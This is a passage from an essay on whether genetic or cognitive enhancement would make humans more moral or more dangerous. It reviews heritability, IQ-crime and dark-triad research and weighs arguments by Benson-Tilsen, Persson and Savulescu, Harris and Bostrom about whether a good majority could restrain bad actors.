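Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genetic variants, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that differ between people. If identical twins are more alike in some behaviour than fraternal twins, and both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, genes probably explain the difference.

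Rhee and Waldman (2002) combined 51 twin and adoption studies in *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Antisocial Behavior*. They attributed 41% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes, 16% to the environment siblings share and 43% to influences that differ between siblings. Their model implies a correlation in antisocial behaviour of 0.57 between identical twins and about 0.34 between fraternal twins. The 43% includes measurement error as well as influences such as different friends and accidents.

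Newer estimates are mostly similar. *Annual Research Review* (2025), a survey of research on children's conduct problems, attributes about 50% of the variation in these problems to genetic differences, and more when children are also callous and unemotional. *Multivariate Genetic Structure of Externalizing Behavior and Structural Brain Development* (2022) puts the genetic share at 42% to 88% for disruptive behaviour in adolescent twins, with a significant drop at age 18 when the twins described themselves.

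*Genetics and Antisocial Behavior*, a commentary on Rhee and Waldman's results, argues that environmental factors confound both twin and adoption studies. For example, parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, which would inflate the estimated genetic share.

DNA studies provide a separate check on the twin estimates. *Uncovering the genetic architecture of broad antisocial behavior* (Tielbeek, Uffelmann and colleagues, 2022) searched the genomes of 85,359 people for variants linked to aggression, delinquency and similar behaviour. It found one clear association, in a gene better known for its role in speech. Common variants together explained 7.7% of the variation, far less than the twin estimates. Rare variants and crude measurement could account for some of the gap, and the twin estimates may also be too high.

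A polygenic score built from these results predicts even less. Among 4,201 young people in Philadelphia, it explained 1.0% of the variation in symptoms of conduct disorder and 0.4% in symptoms of oppositional defiant disorder, a pattern of angry and disobedient behaviour. The highest figure was 3.9%, but it came from only 341 Canadian twins whose teachers had rated them over several years. All the participants had European ancestry, so the score would probably work less well for people of other ancestries.

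Suppose a score explains 1% of the variation in antisocial behaviour, and someone is 2 SDs above average on it. If the behaviour follows a bell curve, that person's chance of being among the most antisocial 1% rises only from 1% to about 1.6%. Nearly everyone with a high score would be unremarkable, and most of the worst offenders wouldn't have a high score.

Later polygenic scores for a broader tendency to impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour have similar limits. *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* (2025) reports that one such score explained 0.1% to 2.3% of the variation in conduct problems, attention problems and callousness. *Using polygenic scores to assess liability to antisocial behavior* (2025) compared 227 people who had committed homicide with 254 others and reports that a score based on ten variants explained 1.1% to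 1.5% of the liability.

All these studies measure visible misbehaviour better than they measure lack of concern. A hot-tempered teenager with several convictions may love his friends and regret his fights, while a cold but careful executive who ruins thousands of pensioners may never have broken a school rule.

### Upbringing and culture

Cruel parents more often have aggressive children, but they also pass on their genes, so this pattern alone doesn't show whether the cruelty caused the aggression. Adoption studies help separate the effects of genes and upbringing. One such study, *An examination of early socioeconomic status and neighborhood disadvantage* (2024), cites estimates that shared surroundings explain about 20% of the variation in antisocial behaviour, a larger share than for other behavioural traits. This suggests that a good home and neighbourhood can make a real difference,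 although the adolescent twin study found only a small and statistically uncertain effect.

The effect of culture is less clear. Sanz-García and colleagues found no significant difference in psychopathy between countries, but their samples came from only seven countries, all rich and Western. The evidence on generosity is conflicting. *Social preferences across different populations* describes research in which people from societies with more market trade gave more in dictator games, while Engel found more giving in less developed countries.

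The evidence that conditions matter is clearer for serious violence. Homicide rates in Western Europe fell at least tenfold between the late Middle Ages and the twentieth century, probably too fast for genetic change to be the main reason. Violence could still be highly heritable, because heritability concerns differences between people living under similar conditions. A change in law, policing or upbringing can make nearly everyone less violent while the same people remain the most violent.

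### What "human values" can mean

Given this spread, "human values" describes a distribution of motives rather than one set that every human has. Most people care a good deal about some others and much less about strangers, and a small share are dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the smartest humans have the same basic prosocial motivations as the rest of us is at best true of people in the middle of the distribution.

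Enhancement could therefore leave average kindness unchanged and still make the population more dangerous. Suppose again that concern for others follows a bell curve and that the lowest 1% are dangerous. If enhancement moved each person's concern up or down at random, typically by half an SD, the average would stay the same, but about 1.9% of people would fall below the old threshold. With random changes of a full SD, the share would be 5%. Just as many people would move into the range of the kidney donors, but that would offset the danger only if they were able to stop the others.

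## Are more intelligent people more moral?

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the motives of the smartest people, those people should care about others roughly as much as average people do. They could still behave differently, because someone with a well-paid job has less reason to steal and someone who thinks ahead is less likely to hit someone. Most of the research measures behaviour or questionnaire answers, so it tests their claim about motives only indirectly.

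### Cooperation

The prisoner's dilemma is a game economists use to study cooperation, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had a total of 792 British university students play this and similar games for money. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12.

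In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. But after every round, each pair had a 75% chance of playing another, which makes four rounds on average. Against a partner who cooperates until you defect and then defects for good, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points if you keep cooperating, but only 50 + 3 × 25 = 125 if you defect from the start.

The researchers grouped the students by their scores on an intelligence test taken on an earlier day, without telling them they had done so. The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. During the session, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the others.

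This large gap probably came more from better strategy than from kindness. Proto and colleagues asked the students afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, and the two groups gave similar answers. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. Cooperating with a willing partner would still have earned more than defecting, but it was riskier. If unwilling partners always defected, cooperating was worthwhile only with at least a 38% chance of meeting a willing one, compared with 16% in the longer game. Kinder people would presumably have cooperated more in both versions.

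Less able students were also more likely to defect right after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but ruined a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, where someone knows a rule but fails to apply it. In games without that temptation, the two groups coordinated about equally well. When the researchers sorted students by agreeableness instead, the more agreeable groups had only a temporary advantage.

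People can use the same skill for bad purposes. Companies in a price-fixing cartel face much the same problem as the students, since each could gain by secretly undercutting the others. More intelligent executives might keep the agreement going longer, at their customers' expense.

Proto and colleagues mention one result that fits kindness better. In a trust game that Burks and colleagues described in 2009, people with higher IQs handed over more money when they moved first. They also returned more to partners who had trusted them, and less to partners who hadn't. Handing over money can be a shrewd bet that the other person will return it. But returning it looks more like real fairness, because there was no later round in which to benefit from doing so.

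In mixed-ability sessions, cooperation rose among both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves, and by the end they earned similar amounts. The higher-scoring students don't seem to have exploited the others, but nobody knew anyone's score. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players their own and their partner's scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less, and cooperation fell. In another game, players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. When those outcomes weren't very unequal, higher-scoring players tried to force the one they preferred. Enhanced people would often know who else was enhanced, so these results may be a better guide to how they would treat unenhanced people.

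### Violent crime

Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, studied 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975. Nearly all Swedish men took an intelligence test at about 18 for military service, and the researchers matched the men's scores to their convictions up to 2009. Violent crime included assault, robbery, threats and homicide, but not sexual offences. In a subsample of 119,195 pairs of full brothers, 6.6% of the men had a violent conviction, and those men had scored about 10 IQ points lower on average than the rest.

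The army graded ability in nine bands, each half an SD wide. Frisell and colleagues used a probit model, which turns a position on a bell curve into a probability, and found that each band upwards lowered the position by 0.19. When they compared full brothers with each other, the effect was only 0.10. From these figures, the approximate chances of a violent conviction would be:

| Ability | Comparing all men (0.19 per band) | Comparing full brothers (0.10 per band) |
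|---|---|---|
| IQ 100 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| IQ 115 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| IQ 130 | 0.9% | 2.2% |

Brothers who grow up together share a home, a neighbourhood and usually the same parents. If differences in these make some boys both less able and more violent, the link between ability and violence should be weaker when brothers are compared, and it was. Errors in the intelligence test also weaken the link, but on their own they would probably have reduced the effect only to between 0.14 and 0.17.

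Family income doesn't seem to be the most important factor that brothers share. Adjusting for income, single motherhood and town size reduced the effect among all men only from 0.19 to 0.18. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a Finnish sibling comparison of more than 650,000 people, also found no sign that low family income causes arrests for violent crime. Frisell and colleagues speculate that the important factor may be parenting.

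Galloway and Pudney's *Initiation into crime* likewise found that more intelligent young men in Norway were much less likely to start offending, even after allowing for family history. Schwartz (2015) cites studies that link lower intelligence to sexual assault as well.

However, some of the able men may have committed violent crimes without being caught. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are easier to identify, and may be more truthful and do worse under interrogation. If ability had no effect on violence, men with an IQ of 100 would have to be about six times as likely to be convicted for the same conduct as men with an IQ of 130. That difference seems too large for crimes like assault, where the victim can often name the attacker. On the estimate from brothers, they would have to be only about two and a half times as likely, which is less far-fetched. So intelligence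 probably reduces violence, but by an uncertain amount.

Comparing brothers also can't control for genes that differ between them, such as variants that make one brother both less intelligent and more impulsive. And convictions for violence are weak evidence about fraud, blackmail or abuse of office.

### Callousness

Psychologists have also studied whether callous people are more or less intelligent than others. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples, totaling 10,313 participants, to measure how intelligence correlates with the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people coldly for one's own ends). The average correlations were between −0.05 and 0.03, and none was statistically significant. The samples excluded prisoners and psychiatric patients, and nearly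 all the studies came from the United States or Canada.

Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, combined 143 studies, including offenders. The correlation between intelligence and psychopathy was small, at −0.075, based on 34,253 people. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were both about 0.02 and not significant. If 1% of people of average intelligence are psychopaths, the psychopathy correlation implies that about 0.7% of people with an IQ of 130 are.

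Michels found that intelligence was negatively linked to the impulsive and criminal side of psychopathy but unrelated to the manipulative side, which includes superficial charm and an inflated sense of importance. Psychopathy may therefore be slightly rarer among very intelligent people, but those who have it may also be more patient, which is worrying if the harm they could do depends on planning. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies in which the more intelligent people with psychopathic personalities may have been more violent than the less intelligent ones.

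The link could also be stronger than −0.075. Michels pooled the original data from seven studies, covering 966 people, and found a correlation of −0.32. The separate datasets mostly showed correlations of around −0.1, so differences between the studies may partly explain the stronger pooled result. The participants' average IQ was 93, so few can have been highly gifted.

Sadism may matter more than any of these traits, but the evidence on it is thin. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that builds online tools for better decisions, found a correlation of −0.24 between IQ and sadism among 701 people. This is encouraging, but it comes from only one sample. Intelligent sadists may also recognise and avoid answers that would make them look bad, so questionnaires could make intelligent people seem less sadistic than they are.

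### Does expertise in ethics improve behaviour?

Enhancement might make people behave better by improving how they reason about right and wrong. Professional ethicists do this reasoning for a living, so their behavior is one test of the idea. *The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) brings together 18 comparisons between ethicists and other academics, mostly other philosophers, and reports no significant difference in 15 of them. For the two measures of charity, the result depended on the comparison group.

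Ethicists did worse than other philosophers on a measure of library book returns. Among ethics books off the shelf at leading libraries, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books. Ethicists answered 62% of emails that appeared to come from students, while other philosophers answered 59%. When Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled about 18,000 observations, ethicists had broken the relevant norm in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%.

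Ethicists did hold stricter views on some questions. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields. Of the ethicists, 60% thought it was morally bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors.

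An earlier article, *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013), calls such results a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over how people behave. But all three groups were professors, so they probably differed little in general intelligence. The studies test the effect of extra practice in moral reasoning among people who are already intelligent. Returning library books is also a minor duty, and Schwitzgebel and Rust admit that they didn't measure whether ethicists are gentler with their children or better at resisting a false ideology.

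If moral conclusions have little effect on what people do, an enhanced person who reasons their way to a terrible conclusion may also fail to act on it. This is only slightly reassuring, because skipping a hamburger is a sacrifice for the person who does it, while acting on a convenient conclusion might hurt only other people.

### Honesty with oneself

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that enhanced researchers would notice when they were rationalising. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews experiments on myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of what one already believes, and finds that it has very little relation to intelligence.

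In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash. About 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students in the upper half for intelligence were as biased towards their own country as those in the lower half. The more intelligent half also wasn't less biased on any of 15 other issues on which people's habits or loyalties influenced their beliefs, such as whether smokers accepted the dangers of second-hand smoke.

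Intelligence helps more when people know what to guard against. When experimenters tell participants to ignore their beliefs and judge only whether an argument is logically valid, the more intelligent participants do better. Scores on tests of rational thinking also generally rise with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems (Burgoyne et al., 2021, *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*). So an enhanced researcher who deliberately checked for bias might do very well, but people are least likely to check when they feel sure of their good intentions.

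Most of these participants were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general public, so any effect of intelligence would be harder to detect. But some of the correlations were zero, so this narrower range is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### The Nuremberg defendants

After the Second World War, an American prison psychologist gave a German version of a standard American intelligence test to 21 leading Nazis awaiting trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was 128, according to The Vintage News (2016), a level that only about 2% of people reach. History Room (2021) lists scores from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published antisemitic propaganda, to 143 for the banker Hjalmar Schacht.

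The court acquitted Schacht, who had spent time in a concentration camp. Everything Everywhere's *The Nuremberg Personality Tests* reports that the next highest IQ score, 141, belonged to Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who ran the occupied Netherlands and was responsible for deporting tens of thousands of Jews. Hermann Göring and Karl Dönitz both scored 138. Famous Trials recounts that Dönitz had ordered German submarine crews not to rescue survivors of the ships they sank. Without the three acquitted men, the average score is still about 127.

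These scores prove that highly intelligent people can commit atrocities, but not how often they do. The men had risen to the top of a government, and senior officials in most governments would probably score well above average. To estimate how intelligence affected the risk of taking part, a researcher would need to compare the share of equally intelligent Germans who refused with the share among those of average intelligence.

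The highest of these scores is also less than 3 SDs above the mean. The scores show that a gain of 30 or 40 points doesn't reliably make someone decent, but they aren't evidence about people at 190.

### How far up the scale does the evidence reach?

People with very high IQs are so rare that even the Swedish data contain few of them. If IQ follows a bell curve, about 950 of the 700,514 men would have been at 145 or above, and about 22 at 160 or above. The army's highest band also began at an IQ of about 126, so it grouped good university students with once-in-a-generation mathematicians. A group the size of the one O'Boyle and colleagues studied would typically include about 14 people above 145 and nobody above 160.

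Some studies specifically recruit gifted people. In 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following more than 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs of at least 135, and later American researchers have followed children who did exceptionally well in mathematics. Both groups achieved far more than average, but their degrees, careers and patents don't show how kindly they treated other people, which is much harder to measure.

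In *Criminal Genius* (2016), the criminologist James Oleson reports that several hundred adults with IQs averaging near 150 admitted to more offences than a comparison group did. This seems to contradict the Swedish results, but many of his participants belonged to a high-IQ society, and people who join one may be unusual in other ways. They may also have felt freer to boast about breaking the law. I would give the Swedish registers more weight on violence among moderately able men, and treat the question as open for people with IQs near 150.

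### Born able or made able

Nearly all this evidence concerns people who were born intelligent or became so in the ordinary course of growing up. They often have intelligent, well-educated parents and usually do well at school, which leads to better jobs and more law-abiding friends. These advantages could make them behave better even if intelligence itself had no direct effect.

Some of these advantages depend on being more able than other people. If a bright man stays out of prison because he can outcompete most others for a good job, raising everyone's IQ by 30 points wouldn't improve his chances of getting that job. Everyone might still gain from better foresight, which helped Proto and colleagues' students and doesn't depend on being ahead of anyone else. Researchers don't know how much of the lower crime rate among more intelligent people comes from foresight and how much from outcompeting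 others.

Comparing brothers comes closest to embryo selection, because brothers differ partly through the same random inheritance of genes that parents would be influencing. On that estimate, a gain of six IQ points would lower the chance of a violent conviction from about 5.4% to 4.5%. Even this estimate assumes that intelligence accounts for the whole difference in convictions between brothers. Illness, injury and different friends also make brothers differ, and any of these could affect behaviour directly.

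The closest evidence on people who become more intelligent after birth comes from schooling. When Norway lengthened compulsory education, young men's test scores rose, and a similar reform in Sweden reduced men's criminal convictions. But an extra year at school, unlike an implant that raised someone's IQ, also keeps teenagers occupied and teaches them a trade.

### What a correlation near zero says about an IQ of 205

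The simplest forecast for people 7 SDs above the mean in IQ assumes that each extra point keeps having the same effect. With Michels's correlation of −0.075, they would be about half an SD less psychopathic than average, and about 0.2% of them would pass a threshold for psychopathy that 1% of people pass today. For embryos, the genetic correlations are a better guide, because an ordinary correlation also reflects upbringing and circumstances.

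For violent crime, the answer depends on which Swedish estimate is extended to higher IQs. The comparison of all men gives a chance of conviction of about 1 in 100,000 at an IQ of 205, while the comparison of brothers gives about 1 in 770. They differ by a factor of less than three at an IQ of 130 but by more than a hundred at 205, which is too far beyond the data for either to be very reliable.

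A correlation near zero is even less informative if the relationship changes somewhere above the observed range. Suppose callousness is unrelated to intelligence up to an IQ of 145, but every 15 points above that make people 1 SD more callous on average. Because so few people are above 145, the correlation across the whole population would be only about 0.001. Nobody would notice this even with the 34,253 participants in Michels's analysis, because chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.005 in a sample that size. Yet people with an IQ of 205 would be 4 SDs more callous on average, and about 95% of them would exceed the level of callousness that only 1% of people exceed now.

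Nothing in the evidence suggests such a sharp turn, and the same calculation would work for a sudden rise in kindness. But the calculation shows why decades of near-zero correlations among students and prisoners can't rule out a sharp turn. Those correlations are still strong evidence against the idea that intelligence steadily makes people either callous or kind across the ordinary range, where most people would still be after gaining 30 points.

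Researchers could extend that range without enhancing anyone. Roughly 260,000 people should have an IQ of 160 or more, although ordinary tests can't identify them precisely. In the example above, they would be at least 1 SD more callous than average. A study of a hundred of them would easily detect that difference, provided the researchers asked people who knew them well and didn't rely on their own answers. About 2,300 people should have an IQ of 175 or more, which is probably enough for one more small study. Almost nobody has an IQ above about 190, so studying that range would require enhanced people.

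## Would good enhanced people keep bad ones in check?

If intelligence has little effect on callousness, as most measured correlations suggest, an enhanced population would contain roughly the same share of dangerous people as today's. The remaining question is whether everyone else could still stop them.

### The moral-majority argument

Benson-Tilsen expects the moral majority to keep restraining dangerous people as long as nearly everyone can get enhancement. Anything that makes everyone better at solving problems should also make the majority better at regulating the few, and he thinks it might improve the majority's opinions about what is moral. For example, a brilliant fraudster would face a far larger number of auditors, detectives and journalists who had gained as much as he had.

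Good enhanced people can best keep bad ones in check if stopping wrongdoing depends on the same abilities as committing it. In his own list of counter-arguments, which mostly concerns the regulation of AI research, Benson-Tilsen notes that much of the work of stopping it depends on other things. Someone has to explain the danger to many people, they need time to take it in, and officials need time to negotiate rules. If extra intelligence halves the time it takes to design a weapon but cuts the time it takes to pass a law by only a tenth, the good majority falls behind even though its members gained just as many IQ points. He thinks the balance could also shift quite suddenly once offenders can overwhelm regulators, as happens with tax evasion and pirated media.

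With embryo methods, the majority would also arrive late. Even if every baby were enhanced from some year onwards, only about one in nine people aged 20 to 64 would be enhanced 25 years later. Nearly all judges, police chiefs and ministers would still have ordinary abilities.

Benson-Tilsen also expects more intelligent people to notice dangers sooner. Someone who understands exponential growth can tell from the first thousand cases of a new disease how soon it will become dangerous. Wei Dai doubts that this extends to the largest problems. In the discussion under Benson-Tilsen's post, he estimates that about 11 million people have IQs above 145, and points out that almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Later estimates in the thread ranged from about 1 million to 7.5 million, which hardly affects his point. Dai suggests that strategic competence may have surprisingly little to do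 with intelligence, in which case enhancement could create harder problems without producing many more people who see them coming. But many people with such high IQs may disagree with him about the danger, or have no job that would pay them to work on it.

Benson-Tilsen also uses the reversal test, which checks for bias towards the status quo. He thinks making people less intelligent would not lower the risk of catastrophe. He also argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it probably helps. He raises an objection himself, which is that institutions have adapted to people as they are, so the present level may be safer than it looks. Someone could also dispute his claim that lower intelligence wouldn't reduce the risk, since a population unable to engineer a virus would be safe from engineered viruses.

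The argument also holds only if the majority acts rightly. In Reserve Police Battalion 101, the men who refused to shoot were a minority who went against the group's norm.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu set out an opposing case in 2008. John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes its five claims before attacking them. In short, they are:

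1. Causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even individuals become able to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
3. In a population as large as humanity, a few people are bound to want to cause such harm, unless moral enhancement is very extensive.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
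5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and faster progress makes it more so, until effective moral enhancement arrives.

Persson and Savulescu illustrate the first claim with the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where one man killed 32 people, most of them within minutes. They write that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in the same time. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a 2009 flight to Detroit carrying 290 people. Harris also argues that giving 32 children a polio vaccine takes about as long as the shooting did, and that both vaccines and semi-automatic guns took a long time to develop.

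In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that it is easier to harm people than to help them. They write that most drivers could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to cover every country, but people could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing a modified virus in every major airport.

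The point about opportunities is true, but it matters little for restraint. Rescues like Schuringa's are rare mainly because bombings are rare, and a defender needs an opportunity only when somebody attacks. Restraint depends on how hard an attack is to stop compared with how hard it is to carry out. Persson and Savulescu themselves note that pilots, doctors and chefs often have hundreds of lives in their hands, and that laws and security measures prevent or discourage abuse. Benson-Tilsen has this sort of restraint in mind. The house of cards is more worrying, because an attacker who finds one weak point can succeed even if defenders guard all the others.

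Defenders can sometimes catch up. Persson and Savulescu wrote that Ebola would be harder to block than smallpox, because the vaccine they knew of had worked only in monkeys and only within 30 minutes of exposure. In 2019, European and American regulators approved a practical vaccine against the deadliest species of the virus. By then, an epidemic in West Africa had killed more than 11,000 people.

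### The same premise, opposite conclusions

Benson-Tilsen agrees that harming is easier than helping, but he thinks this favours enhancement. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, while a surgeon has to know where to cut, what to do next and how to care for the patient afterwards. A pile of nuclear material that melts down is much easier to make than one that produces usable energy. Since doing great good takes more ideas than doing great harm, he expects extra intelligence to contribute more to good than to harm.

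He adds that people trying to do good on a large scale often get only one attempt. The United States, for example, can't test a dozen forms of government for a century each and then choose the best. Someone who only wants to destroy can usually learn from a failure and try again. He thinks intelligence helps most with problems that allow only one attempt, because they require foresight.

Both sides could be right about different harms. Extra intelligence adds little to attacks that anyone can already carry out, such as driving into a crowd, but it could help a great deal with attacks that malicious people want to carry out but can't. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists. When it sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, nobody caught the disease, because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Two years later it killed more than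 a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. A more capable team with the same aims might have killed thousands. Benson-Tilsen's argument is not very reassuring about weapons like these, because attackers lack the understanding and skill to use them well. Defenders also have to stop every attempt, because attackers can keep trying.

In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Michael Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover some if science continues under present institutions. He warns that intelligence augmentation could create new risks of misuse.

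Recipes also let people abuse discoveries that others made. A kind enhanced biologist might publish a method for making better vaccines, and an unenhanced fanatic could use the same method to make a virus deadlier. Stopping every bad enhanced person wouldn't prevent that.

### People who would use any weapon

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He thinks many cities would have been lost, because among millions of people a few would act out of hatred, revenge, delusion, a wish to extort money or mere curiosity. His hypothesis is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

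- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance.

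Nearly everyone in Bostrom's default condition already opposes the destruction of cities, but he hypothesizes that this may not be enough to prevent it. He calls the people who would do it anyway the apocalyptic residual, and finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and can't be deterred. Even guaranteed punishment wouldn't stop someone who expects to die in the attack.

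Halving the number of such people would also reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, Bostrom estimates, because nobody knows how destructive the weapon would be. Devastating civilisation might take a thousand attackers or just one. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers is a shift of only 0.3 of a power of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 7.5%.

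He is more hopeful when only a small, identifiable group can use the weapon, such as biologists in one type of laboratory. Screening applicants to those laboratories could then make a real difference for a few years. If an attack required an IQ of 190, the enhanced would be such a group at first. But screening would help less as enhancement spread, or once someone wrote instructions for the attack that other people could follow.

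### How many attacks would others have to stop?

Two calculations show how much restraint an enhanced population might need. All the inputs are illustrative.

First, suppose that malevolence follows a bell curve and that bad actors are the 1% of today's population who score highest on it. If malevolence is unrelated to intelligence, 1% of enhanced people would also be bad actors. Even a weak correlation would change this considerably at high IQs:

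| Correlation between malevolence and intelligence | Bad actors at IQ 145 (+3 SD) | Bad actors at IQ 205 (+7 SD) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.4% | 0.12% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| +0.1 | 2.1% | 5.1% |

At the hopeful figure of 0.4%, 10,000 enhanced people would include 40 bad actors. If each had a 1% chance per year of attempting a catastrophe, there would be an average of 0.4 attempts a year, or 40 a century. Other people would have to stop 39 of those 40 to limit the successes to one a century on average.

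| Enhanced people | Bad actors | Attempts per century | Share that others must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | 400 | 400 | 99.75% |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 99.975% |

In every row there are 249 other people for each bad actor. If those people stop the same share of attempts in every row, the number of successes grows in proportion to the population. When a single success is a catastrophe, the risk therefore rises with the population even though the ratio of good people to bad stays the same.

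One successful attack a century is also a low standard, because if attacks succeed at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in a given century is 63%. To cut that chance to 10%, even the population of 10,000 would have to stop about 99.7% of attempts.

The 1% yearly chance may be far too high. Most malevolent people want money, status or a particular victim, and don't want to wreck the world they live in. If the true chance were a hundred times lower, 10,000 enhanced people would make only 0.4 attempts in a century, which would meet the standard even if nobody stopped any of them. But a million enhanced people would again make 40 attempts, and the others would again have to stop 97.5% of them.

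Well-meaning people can also cause catastrophes by mistake. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that one "global village idiot" might be too many. If each of the 9,960 good people in the smallest group had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of making a potentially catastrophic error, together they would make about one a year, more than double the number of deliberate attempts. Harris expects cognitive enhancement to make people less foolish. But enhanced people might also work on more dangerous things.

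### Can restraint keep up with numbers?

It could, because detection can improve much faster than the number of attempts grows. Suppose that each colleague, friend or relative who could notice a plot has a 30% chance of noticing and stopping it, independently of the others. With 11 such people, about 2% of plots get through, which meets the standard for a population of 10,000. A population of 100,000 would need only six more such people for each plot, which would cut the share that get through to about 0.2%.

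This calculation supports the moral majority, but it depends on the witnesses being independent. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first large group of enhanced people might form a close community whose members share the same mistakes and check one another's flaws less. Both they and the rest of society might trust the group too much. If all the witnesses overlook the same 5% of plots, perhaps because they admire the plotter's work, adding more witnesses can't raise the share stopped above 95%. Two attempts a century would then succeed among 10,000 people, and 20 among 100,000.

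People from outside the group, including unenhanced people, would be useful here. One observer who is less impressed might help more than another dozen colleagues. Outsiders may not understand an enhanced chemist's research, but they can notice that he is lying about where he spends his evenings.

Capable plotters may also need fewer accomplices who could betray them. For example, a terrorist who has learned to do the jobs of a chemist, an engineer and a driver can work alone.

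### Who would choose enhancement first?

The 0.4% figure assumes that bad actors are no keener on enhancement than other people. Benson-Tilsen gives reasons to think the first users could be unusual. If there are good reasons for caution, the people who go ahead may be more reckless, selfish or overconfident than average. Parents who use a controversial technology may also tend to ignore norms, or to enlist their children in a cause. Governments that allow enhancement despite other countries' objections may also ignore agreements on dangerous research.

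A modest bias of this kind could cancel the benefit of the hopeful correlation. If bad actors were three times as likely as others to become early users, their share would rise from 0.4% to about 1.2%, and the population of 10,000 would have to stop about 99.2% of attempts.

The effect would be weaker for embryos, because parents choose for a child who only partly resembles them. Suppose both parents are one standard deviation above average in malevolence, and genes account for 40% of the variation in it. If upbringing makes no difference, about 2.2% of such couples' children would be more malevolent than 99% of people are today. Living with reckless or domineering parents could raise that share.

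The bias would probably shrink as enhancement became ordinary. Parents already use embryo screening to protect their children from disease, which doesn't suggest that they are reckless. A ban could make the bias worse, since only people willing to break the law or able to travel somewhere enhancement is legal would still use it.

Hostility towards enhanced people could also raise the share of bad actors. If persecution made the whole group 0.3 SD more malevolent on average, the share as malevolent as today's top 1% would slightly more than double. Persecution would probably also weaken detection, because people who fear the police are less likely to report a friend to them. Benson-Tilsen also worries that unenhanced people might lose faith in their ability to influence the enhanced and give up trying. If they did, much of the moral majority would stop helping to restrain bad actors.

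### Institutions built for ordinary people

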